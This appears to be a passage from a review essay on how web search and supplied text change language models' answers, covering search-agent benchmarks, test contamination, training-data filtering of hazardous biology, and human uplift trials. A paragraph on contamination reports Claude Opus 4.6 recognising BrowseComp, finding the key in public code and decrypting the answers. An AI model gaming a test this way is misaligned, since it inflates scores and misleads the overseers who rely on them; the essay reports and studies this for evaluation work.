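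The closed-book conditions also differed between models. DeepSeek answered with its reasoning switched off, which probably lowered its score, because reasoning helps models recall facts. MiniMax solved about twice as many questions as the other open models in the closed-book test, although it has 230 billion weights and they have at least 744 billion. Broader knowledge therefore seems an unlikely reason for its high score. Its training data may have included some of the questions, or text based on them.

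*DeepStress* (2026) reports a very different result. In its tests, models that answered BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching almost always scored close to zero. The choice of models and the instructions may each explain some of the difference. The closed-book prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* told models to commit to a candidate that fits most of the clues and to make an educated guess when uncertain. A model that guesses this way four times would give some correct answers that a cautious model would never give.

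Tools helped much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions from experts around the world. MiniMax M2.5, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2.6 gained only 5.8, 8.0 and 9.0 points, and Seed had already solved 50.2% of the questions closed-book. This fits the results on other science and mathematics tests, where models often struggle more with reasoning than with finding information. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports a larger gain for Grok 4, from 25.4% to 38.6% with web access.

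### Searching for evidence that isn't there

The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers then removed every evidence document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Agents could search as usual but found only irrelevant pages and distractors. If search only added information, agents should still have been able to give the answers they remembered. Instead, every model did worse than it had without searching:

| Model | Closed-book (pass@4) | Search without evidence (pass@4) |
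|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a failure. It argues that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses, and that a good agent would keep a plausible answer when search finds no evidence for it.

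There is a more charitable reading, because finding no support is a reason to doubt a guess. Suppose a guess has probability $g$ of being right. A search finds support for a right guess with probability $s$, and apparent support for a wrong one with probability $f$. After a search that finds no support, the probability that the guess is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{no support}) = \frac{g(1-s)}{g(1-s) + (1-g)(1-f)}.$$

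With $g = 0.25$, $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, this is $0.05/(0.05+0.675)$, or about 7%. The agents could not detect that someone had removed the documents, so lower confidence in their guesses was justified.

If wrong answers aren't penalized, a guess with a 7% chance of being right is still better than no answer, so doubt alone doesn't explain the fall. The agents must also have withheld their guesses or replaced them. They may have withheld guesses because the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation, while the closed-book prompt told them to guess. The distractors may have led them to replace guesses. These came from Google searches on parts of the question, so many would match one or two clues and make a wrong candidate look well supported.

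The accuracy figures don't show how often each of these happened. A fairer comparison would let the agents search, then ask for their best guess using the wording of the closed-book prompt. If accuracy returned to about 26%, that would mean the agents still had their guesses after searching but withheld them.

*DeepStress* ran a related test in which every relevant document was false. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus dropped almost to zero, but agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly. Models probably know the HotpotQA answers well enough to keep them despite false search results. On BrowseComp-Plus, a remembered answer is more often a tentative match to a list of clues, so false documents may easily displace it.

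### Agents that found the evidence and agents that missed it

Liu and Zhu left the evidence in place and recorded which documents each agent retrieved. They ran six open models on all 830 questions with the same tools and retriever. Gold-evidence recall is the share of a question's gold documents that the agent retrieved at any point, averaged over the questions.

| Agent | Correct | Gold-evidence recall | Median searches |
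|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

Accuracy rose with recall, but the most accurate agent made the fewest searches and the least accurate made the most. Agents also made about two to three times as many searches in unsuccessful attempts as in successful ones, and most of the extra searches found no new evidence.

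The comparison across agents could reflect that better models are better at both searching and answering, so Liu and Zhu looked at the 366 questions on which some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

Liu and Zhu infer that 2.2% is a ceiling on closed-book answering, so recall isn't just a stand-in for what the agents already knew. But the test with the evidence removed undermines this inference. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 took part in both studies, on the same set of questions. Closed-book, they solved 22.5% to 25.5% of them in four attempts. Even if they got each solved question right only once, their average on a single attempt would be 5.6% to 6.4%. After searching without the evidence, the same models solved only 2.3% to 9.4% in four attempts. A failed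 search can evidently suppress an answer that the model would otherwise have given, so the 2.2% measures what agents answer after a failed search, which can be much less than they know. (The comparison is rough, because the closed-book scores cover all 830 questions and not just the 366.)

A selection effect also lowers the 2.2%. An agent that remembers the right answer can search for it by name, which makes the gold document easier to find. Suppose an agent starts with the right guess in 20 of 100 attempts, and finds the document in 18 of those 20 and in 48 of the other 80. It misses the document in 34 attempts, and it had the right guess in only two of them, or 6%. If it drops one of those two guesses because it found no support, its accuracy without the document is 3%, although it started with the right guess in 20% of all attempts.

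The result shows that agents rarely finish with the right answer unless they find the page, but not how many of the successful agents had the answer in mind before they searched. Liu and Zhu acknowledge part of this problem when they write that recall can't separate an agent's skill at writing queries from the knowledge its queries draw on.

Five of the six agents had retrieved no gold document in 52% to 64% of their errors. For Kimi K2.6, the figure was 48%. In more than half of these retrieval failures, the agent hadn't found a single evidence document. All six agents used the same retriever, so the differences in their recall must come from their queries.

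In the remaining errors, the agent had retrieved a gold document. Liu and Zhu attribute some of these errors to formatting, because 18% to 20% of the wrong answers from three agents closely resembled the official answer. These figures probably overstate the effect of formatting, since their similarity measure would also accept the wrong answer "1994" as a near match for "1995".

Liu and Zhu repeated the experiment with four of the agents on the live web, using 200 BrowseComp questions. GLM 5.1 got 64.0% right and DeepSeek V4 Pro 61.5%. They used a language model to judge whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer, and by its judgement 68% to 88% of the errors were due to missing evidence. The main pattern therefore doesn't depend on the fixed collection, although a language model's judgement is weaker evidence than human labels.

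### Guesses as search queries

*LiveBrowseComp* also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. The share rose above 60% in later rounds. After a failed search, agents often just reworded the query.

*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the agents were confirming guesses when they should have been following the evidence. But guessing can be a good way to search, as the question about the mountain bluebird shows. Kimi K2.6 went through American states and their capitals from memory, used documents to check each against the clues, and dropped those that didn't fit. It reached Idaho after 37 searches. GLM 5.1 also searched for its own guesses. It took the clue about a neighbouring country to mean that the state could be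 outside the United States, and settled on Uttarakhand in India. When the other clues didn't fit, it reinterpreted them instead of giving up the guess, and answered with the Himalayan monal.

The measure also counts some guesses that depend on retrieved text. If an agent reads a page about an award and infers the name of a likely winner, that name first appears in the agent's reasoning, so a query containing it counts as the model's own. The share of queries that come purely from memory is therefore probably lower than reported.

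Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such guesses in *AgentIR*. In one example, an agent looking for a composer searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". On its own, that query returned irrelevant results about video game studios. The agent's reasoning before the query was much more informative. In it, the agent noted that the composer's award was a Grammy, which it had learned from earlier searches, and correctly guessed from memory that the genre was progressive house.

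They trained a retriever to read this reasoning along with the query. Tongyi DeepResearch answered 68% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with this retriever, and 52% with a conventional one twice the size. Memory can't account for the whole 16-point difference, because the reasoning also summarised what the agent had already found and the retriever had extra training on agents' queries. Still, the example shows how a stored fact can help an agent find a document containing something the agent doesn't know.

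Even when search only confirms a guess, it supplies some information. A page that identifies the right answer supplies two bits ($\log_2 4$) if the model has four equally likely candidates, and about 13 bits if it has 10,000. A model that knows more therefore needs less information from the page, but a model with four candidates still can't tell which is right without it.

Agents also seemed to ignore much of the evidence they found. *LiveBrowseComp* counted a retrieved evidence document as used if its content appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, the four agents it examined used between 24.7% and 32.2% of the evidence documents they retrieved.

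This probably exaggerates how much useful evidence the agents failed to use. GLM 5.1 had the lowest rate, but it answered 74.1% of the same benchmark's questions correctly in Liu and Zhu's experiment, which would be unlikely if it had missed three-quarters of the information it needed. Each question has about six evidence documents, and some may support a clue that the agent has already settled, so it has no reason to mention them all.

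### Questions about the last 90 days

One way to remove memory from the test is to ask about events that happened after a model's training ended. The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers built a benchmark of 335 such questions, also called LiveBrowseComp:

1. Collect events from the previous 90 days from public databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes.
2. Remove widely reported events, which developers might add to a model soon after they happen, and facts that are still changing.
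3. Have annotators write a question with several steps, at least one of which depends on a recent page.
4. Check the evidence, and drop the question if older pages would be enough to answer it or if more than one answer fits.
5. Give it to three other annotators, and drop it if any of them solves it within 30 minutes.

One question describes a short film about diaspora made by two production companies, one of them named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, released in March 2026.

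All the models scored below 2% closed-book. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4). This is some of the clearest evidence that search agents can supply answers, because the models could answer almost none of the questions from memory. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) found a similar but less clear-cut difference on 800 English and Chinese questions about recent facts. Frontier models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

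All 11 models scored lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. The drops ranged from 13.8 points (DeepSeek V3.2) to 35.8 points (Seed 2.0) and averaged 28.6, although the paper's abstract gives the range as 25 to 40. People found the two benchmarks about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones. The researchers conclude that the models scored lower because they could no longer rely on memory.

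If that were the whole explanation, models that could answer more questions closed-book should have fallen further. Six of the models have scores for both:

| Model | Closed-book on BrowseComp-Plus (pass@4) | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
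| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

The correlation is weak, at about 0.3 (calculated). MiniMax solved about twice as many questions closed-book as the others but fell only two to three points more than the average of the six.

Memory could still explain much of the fall if it helps mainly by suggesting candidates. A model that can't name the right state may know enough American geography to draw up a short list, but it can't do the same for obscure films released last month. A closed-book test doesn't measure this kind of help. The fall could also come from training on BrowseComp-style questions or from leaked BrowseComp answers. The human trial makes it less likely that recent pages are simply harder to find, although most people failed on both benchmarks.

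On BrowseComp, agents answered a distinct group of questions within very few rounds of searching, as they would if they already suspected the answer. That group largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp. The models' rankings changed less than the abstract suggests when it says that earlier rankings no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

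### Agents that find the test online

An agent on the open web can also raise its score by finding the test online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* measured how often this happened to Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. The three middle columns give the share of questions affected by each level of contamination, from a suspicious web address to a page with the question and its answer. The shares are calculated from the published counts, and one question can count at several levels.

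| Test | Suspicious address | Question or source text | Question and answer | Accuracy without / with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% | 72.5% / 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% | 92.0% / 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 73.2% / 76.2% |
| MedQA | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 89.0% / 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 15.4% / 24.8% |
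| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | Under 0.1% | 0.9% | 28.5% / 40.6% |

The agent's accuracy rose sharply when it found a page with a leaked answer. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 19% of its provisional answers were right before it read such a page and 79% were right one round later. Pages flagged only for a suspicious address didn't reliably improve accuracy. The address filter flagged general sites such as GitHub and Quizlet, so some of those pages may have had nothing to do with the test.

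The paper estimates that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the difference between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions with no suspicious address (20.8%). But search added 14 correct answers on this set, and the detector found leaked answers to only three questions. Unless the detector missed some, leaks can explain at most about two points of the nine-point gain. On MedMCQA, search raised accuracy by 14.9 points, and leaving out the questions with leaked answers lowers it by 2.4. Search also added 12 points on MedXpertQA, where the detector found almost no leaks. So most of the benefit of search on the harder sets seems to come from pages without leaked answers.

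The risk of leakage varies between systems. Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. This made little difference to its score, which was 97% without search and 99% with it. Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as the PubMed database of medical papers, had no leaks on MedQA but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

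BrowseComp's answers are encrypted online, but in March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the key in public code and decrypted the answers, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic found 11 cases among the 1,266 problems in which the answer came from benchmark materials, according to a summary in pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. Nine were ordinary leaks from public sources and two involved decryption, according to another summary, samsen-knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*. The rate of answers taken from benchmark materials was 0.87% when several agents worked together and 0.24% with one agent, probably because several agents read more pages. Even if all 11 answers would otherwise have been wrong, they added less than one percentage point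 to the score.

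## Models trained without hazardous knowledge, then given it as text

A wrong closed-book answer doesn't prove that a model's weights lack a fact. Experimenters can remove most of this doubt by filtering a subject out of the model's training text. If the model then answers questions on the subject after reading a passage about it, the passage almost certainly supplied the missing knowledge. A second model, trained the same way on unfiltered text, shows how much that knowledge would have helped.

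One practical reason to train a model without hazardous knowledge is that once a developer publishes its weights, users can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but they can't bring out knowledge it never had.

### Removing a subject from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more scientific text. They wanted to remove biology relevant to biological weapons, and measured their success with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. WMDP-Bio is a proxy benchmark whose questions cover related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself, so researchers can publish their results without publishing anything dangerous.

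The filter worked like this:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject. The researchers dropped terms that were common in other biology papers, which left 6,178.
2. Software flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.
3. The strong filter dropped all flagged documents. The weak filter did the same for the web pages, but for the later mixture it used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep.
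4. The filtered models read a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The strong filter removed 8.42% of the web pages, or about 35 million documents, and 9.36% of the later mixture. The weak filter removed 4.96% of that mixture. In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of those on the subject, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. Many of the discarded web pages were about the economic or social effects of Covid-19.

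WMDP-Bio also needed repair, because models can often guess the answers. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing, and three other models scored 50% to 55% when they saw only the options and not the question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options together and the software picks the one it finds most probable. The scores below come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that documents the baseline model. (EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that worked on the project with the UK AI Security Institute.)

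| Model | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Unfiltered, knowledge suppressed after training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 56.4% |

Filtering had little effect on general ability. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores are unstable (the unfiltered model's fell by 16 points during the last stage of training), so the gain probably means little.

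The removal was less complete than the common description "near chance" suggests. The strong filter brought the model down to chance when the answer options were scored separately. With the options shown, it removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, and the weak filter removed 50% (calculated). The filtered models may have used general biology to eliminate wrong options, or the filters may have missed some relevant text.

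The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. On the repaired version of the test, with answer options shown, it scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 65%. Filtering would therefore have more knowledge to remove from a typical model of this size.

### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

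The last row of the table shows a model trained on unfiltered data and then put through circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. This model was also trained to resist interference with its internal states. It scored lower on WMDP-Bio than either filtered model, so closed-book answers alone would suggest that it has the least knowledge of the subject.

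O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on unrelated Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their WMDP-Bio scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't improve. The Wikipedia text contained none of the relevant facts, so the further training must have elicited knowledge that the models with circuit breaking still had. The filtered models had little or no knowledge of the subject to elicit.

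The filtered models might instead have done badly because the filter had removed too many examples of multiple-choice biology questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one with the weak filter on about 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. This result is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than questioning a finished model alone could provide.

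### The same questions with and without the passage

For the retrieval test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from the abstract of each of 1,000 papers on the filtered subject. The models answered every question twice, once closed-book and once with the abstract in the input.

The filtered model scored close to random guessing closed-book, but when given the abstract it scored only slightly below the unfiltered model. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without printed values, so this description comes from EleutherAI's summary of the project, *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI suggests a model may do best when it can combine knowledge in its weights with text it is given.

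The abstracts therefore supplied the answers, and the models could use them even though the filter had removed most writing of that kind from their training data. The ability to read scientific abstracts evidently carries over from other subjects.

A simple measure of how far the text made up for the filtering is the share of the knowledge gap that it closed,

$$s = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{open}} - F_{\text{open}}}{U_{\text{closed}} - F_{\text{closed}}},$$

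where $U$ is the unfiltered model's score and $F$ the filtered model's. Suppose, with invented figures, that the unfiltered model scores 45% closed-book and 90% open-book, and the filtered model 27% and 87%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 3, so the text closed 83% of it.

The result depends heavily on what the passage contains. A filtered model that reads competently will close most of the gap if the passage states the answer, but the gap can widen if the passage gives only one of two facts that the question needs. For example, the unfiltered model might rise to 70% because it learned the other fact in training, while the filtered model reaches only 45%. The gap is then 25 points and $s$ is −39%. O'Brien and colleagues tested only passages that state the answer, which is the case most favourable to a filtered model.

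Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths and weaknesses to data filtering. Filtered models that also underwent circuit breaking did badly on the open-book questions, even though the text they were given contained the answers, because circuit breaking impairs a model's ability to process that text as well as to recall facts. No safeguard tested withstood every combined attack.

### What one abstract leaves out

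O'Brien and colleagues describe the questions as hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. But they had asked Claude to write challenging, PhD-level questions that would require deep understanding and solid background knowledge as well as the paper.

The results fit the researchers' description better than the instructions. If the questions had required specialist background, the filtered models should have done much worse than the unfiltered one, unless the general biology left in their training data was background enough. More likely, the model could answer most questions by finding a statement and matching it to one of four options.

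EleutherAI compares the open-book condition to "RAG with perfect retrieval", with no noisy, misleading or conflicting text. Real search falls far short of this, and on BrowseComp-Plus models did worse when they had to search for the evidence than when they were given it. The open-book score is therefore closer to an upper limit on how well a filtered model would score with search than to an estimate of that score.

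A hazardous project would also take far more than answering multiple-choice questions. Someone would have to notice which information was missing, judge which sources to trust and combine them into a plan. The experiment shows that a model trained on filtered data can still answer questions from hazardous text it is given, but not how well it would do these other tasks.

### Knowledge that returns as a definition

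The open-book test supplied almost the whole answer, but Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that much less may be enough. Their paper is about unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model that has already trained on it. At best, unlearning produces a model identical to one that never saw the material, and they argue that even such a model can get the knowledge back through its input. They did not test this with an experiment.

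Their harmless example defines animals by six basic attributes. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to recognise a zebra. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

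In their notation, $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning and $\hat{X}$ the removed material. Their claim is that, with a suitable prompt,

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}).$$

The definition supplies a missing premise, which the model combines with what it knows about cats and stripes. Removing that knowledge too would keep the model from using the definition, but would also damage its knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to keep a model from using forbidden knowledge also have to filter its inputs and outputs.

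The argument is convincing for concepts a model can build from the knowledge it still has. It is weaker for facts the model can't infer, such as the result of a measurement, because the input has to provide each one, however well the model reasons. A filter should therefore be harder to get around when it removes many unrelated details than when it removes one idea. The tiger example also assumes the user already knows the definition. A user who doesn't has to find it or have the model find it.

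Stronger models should need fewer hints, since they can infer more from general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' models were far too weak to show how much of the missing knowledge a frontier model could rebuild this way.

### Filtering word by word

Dropping whole documents from the training data loses a lot of harmless text and can leave stray sentences on the forbidden subject in other documents. Models can learn from such sentences, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, tried to preserve knowledge of biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

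A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not, based on the words on both sides of it. Neither version of the method trained the model to predict the medical tokens. Loss masking left them in the text, where the model could see them, while removal replaced them with a placeholder.

The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models.

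The figure of 7,000 measures how well a model predicts medical wording, which includes vocabulary and style as well as facts. The method directly prevents the model from learning to predict those words, so the figure doesn't mean that the model knows 7,000 times fewer facts. In a free-text answer, one filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford found that the models could repeat medical words from a question but almost always used them wrongly.

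These are closed-book results, but they suggest that the two kinds of filtering could affect reading differently. A model trained on filtered documents may still learn some of the subject's vocabulary from the remaining documents, which would help it understand a supplied abstract. A model trained with token removal has seen little of that vocabulary, so it might gain less from the same abstract. Repeating O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test with such models would check this inference.

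The filtered models seem to retain a rough distinction between medicine and other subjects but lose the distinctions within medicine. Rathi and Radford could tell medical tokens from others almost as well using the filtered models' internal states as using the unfiltered model's, but they had more trouble separating neurology from infectious disease.

### Whether filtering also weakens search

Search agents take many of their search terms from their own knowledge, so filtering could also make a model worse at finding text. A model that confuses cysts with bacteria would probably write poor queries about either, and might not recognise the right page among the results. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers chose the abstract for the model.

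The effect might be small. A user's question may already contain the right technical terms, and an agent can learn others from the first pages it reads. A model may also need only general knowledge to find an introductory article that points to more specialised sources.

Researchers could directly test how filtering affects searching and reading by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and a fixed collection of documents with the evidence labelled. The difference in the share of evidence the models retrieved would show how much filtering harmed searching. Researchers could then give both models all the labelled evidence to measure any remaining difference in reading. EleutherAI has published its models, but they don't follow instructions, so they would first have to be trained to use a search tool.

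### Controlling who gets the text

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. The model would then add little. This argument is most convincing when the information is in a single abstract that a layperson can understand. It is less convincing when the model works out what to look for and connects many sources, since search agents can now answer many research questions that people give up on. Trials with people can directly measure how much the model adds.

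They also see a use for the finding that filtered models can use information given to them as text, even if they never learned it in training. Much of the removed biology has legitimate uses. A developer could offer everyone the same filtered model but connect it to a database of the removed material only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers, which the model couldn't give an anonymous user because it lacks the specialist facts.

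This arrangement only works while the model runs on the developer's own computers, because anyone who downloads the weights can put any text into the input. It also protects only information that is hard to find elsewhere. If a paper is freely available online, restricting one database makes little difference unless the developer also keeps the paper out of the model's web search and stops users from pasting it in.

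One could therefore object to filtering in general, because a developer who could reliably block dangerous text from a model's input and dangerous answers from its output would hardly need to filter the training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such monitoring is unlikely to stop every attempt, so a model that lacks the knowledge provides a second layer of protection. Downloaded models have no such monitoring, but filtering at least forces a user to find the missing text.

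## Trials with people and developers' biological risk assessments

Trials with people can test whether a model adds much when a person could run the same searches alone. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with a baseline, here the internet. One group gets search engines and ordinary websites, and the other gets the same plus a language model. Both groups can reach the same documents, so a difference in their results measures what the model adds beyond access: choosing, combining and explaining sources, and working out why an attempt failed.

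The difference also includes facts the model recalls from its weights that a novice would struggle to find online, and pages the model finds with its own search tool. Separating these would require a third group with access to the internet and a model that can't search. Two detailed trials published in February 2026 had no such group, so they can show how much a model helps but not where its help comes from.

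### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a physical laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Staff gave no technical guidance, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

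The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) did so. The model group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the low rate in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

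After seeing how few people had finished, they decided to combine all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a language model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. If 20% of novices can do a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 28% can do it with a model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The data are compatible with slight harm, no effect or more than a doubling, though they put the chance of some benefit at about 86%.

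The same ratio can't apply to every task. In the internet group, 55.3% of people succeeded at cell culture, so a model could have multiplied that rate by at most 1.8. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended at least 90% of the sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

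People with models also got further through the other tasks. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the completion rate was higher in this group. The steps in a task come in sequence, so a few extra people who make a good start can put one group ahead at every later step. The 21 results are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent. In an analysis that allowed for the sequence, the estimated probability of a benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

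### What the models helped with in the laboratory

The participants' conversations with the models suggest why the benefit was small. People got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. Molecular cloning was harder because they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, which the models often got wrong. The model group requested materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones at about the same rate.

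An expert would have caught many of these errors, but a novice may not know enough to recognise a bad recommendation or ask a useful follow-up question. Using the models more didn't predict success at cell culture either, although heavy users may have been the people having the most trouble.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text does. Practical skill that is hard to put into words is called tacit knowledge. Videos and practice can apparently teach some of it, since more novices succeeded at cell culture than the researchers had expected, even without a model.

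Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had models came to see the models as less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. This is a reason to be careful with studies that ask people to estimate how they would have done without AI.

### A large gain on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. They gave novices questions and design problems from eight sets of biology tests, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each in a single condition. The models were again from mid-2025.

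Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts with internet access but no model scored 22.2%. They had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so time pressure may partly explain why they scored lower than novices with models.

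The result was different in one longer test, where Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that documented the method behind the task. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, which was not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues think that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, much of a model's benefit on such tasks comes from finding the right document, and a person who already has it gains little. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test of filtered models also left out the step of finding the document.

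A single test is weak evidence for that conclusion. The instructions to participants accidentally omitted a required section, and the models sometimes refused to help. The models also didn't receive the paper automatically, so participants who relied on a model may have had worse information than those who just read the paper. A better test would give the paper to half the people in each group and compare the four resulting subgroups.

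Models working alone often beat novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The participants failed to elicit or trust answers that the models could give. Participants who deferred more to the models scored higher, which makes sense on a test where the model is usually better than the person. In Hong and colleagues' cloning task, deferring to a model could have led a novice to order the wrong materials.

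### Why written work and laboratory work can differ

Most early public studies used written work. Hong and colleagues include two from 2024 in this group, one by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research institute, and one by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. Both studied planning and finding information, and both predate the models in the 2026 trials.

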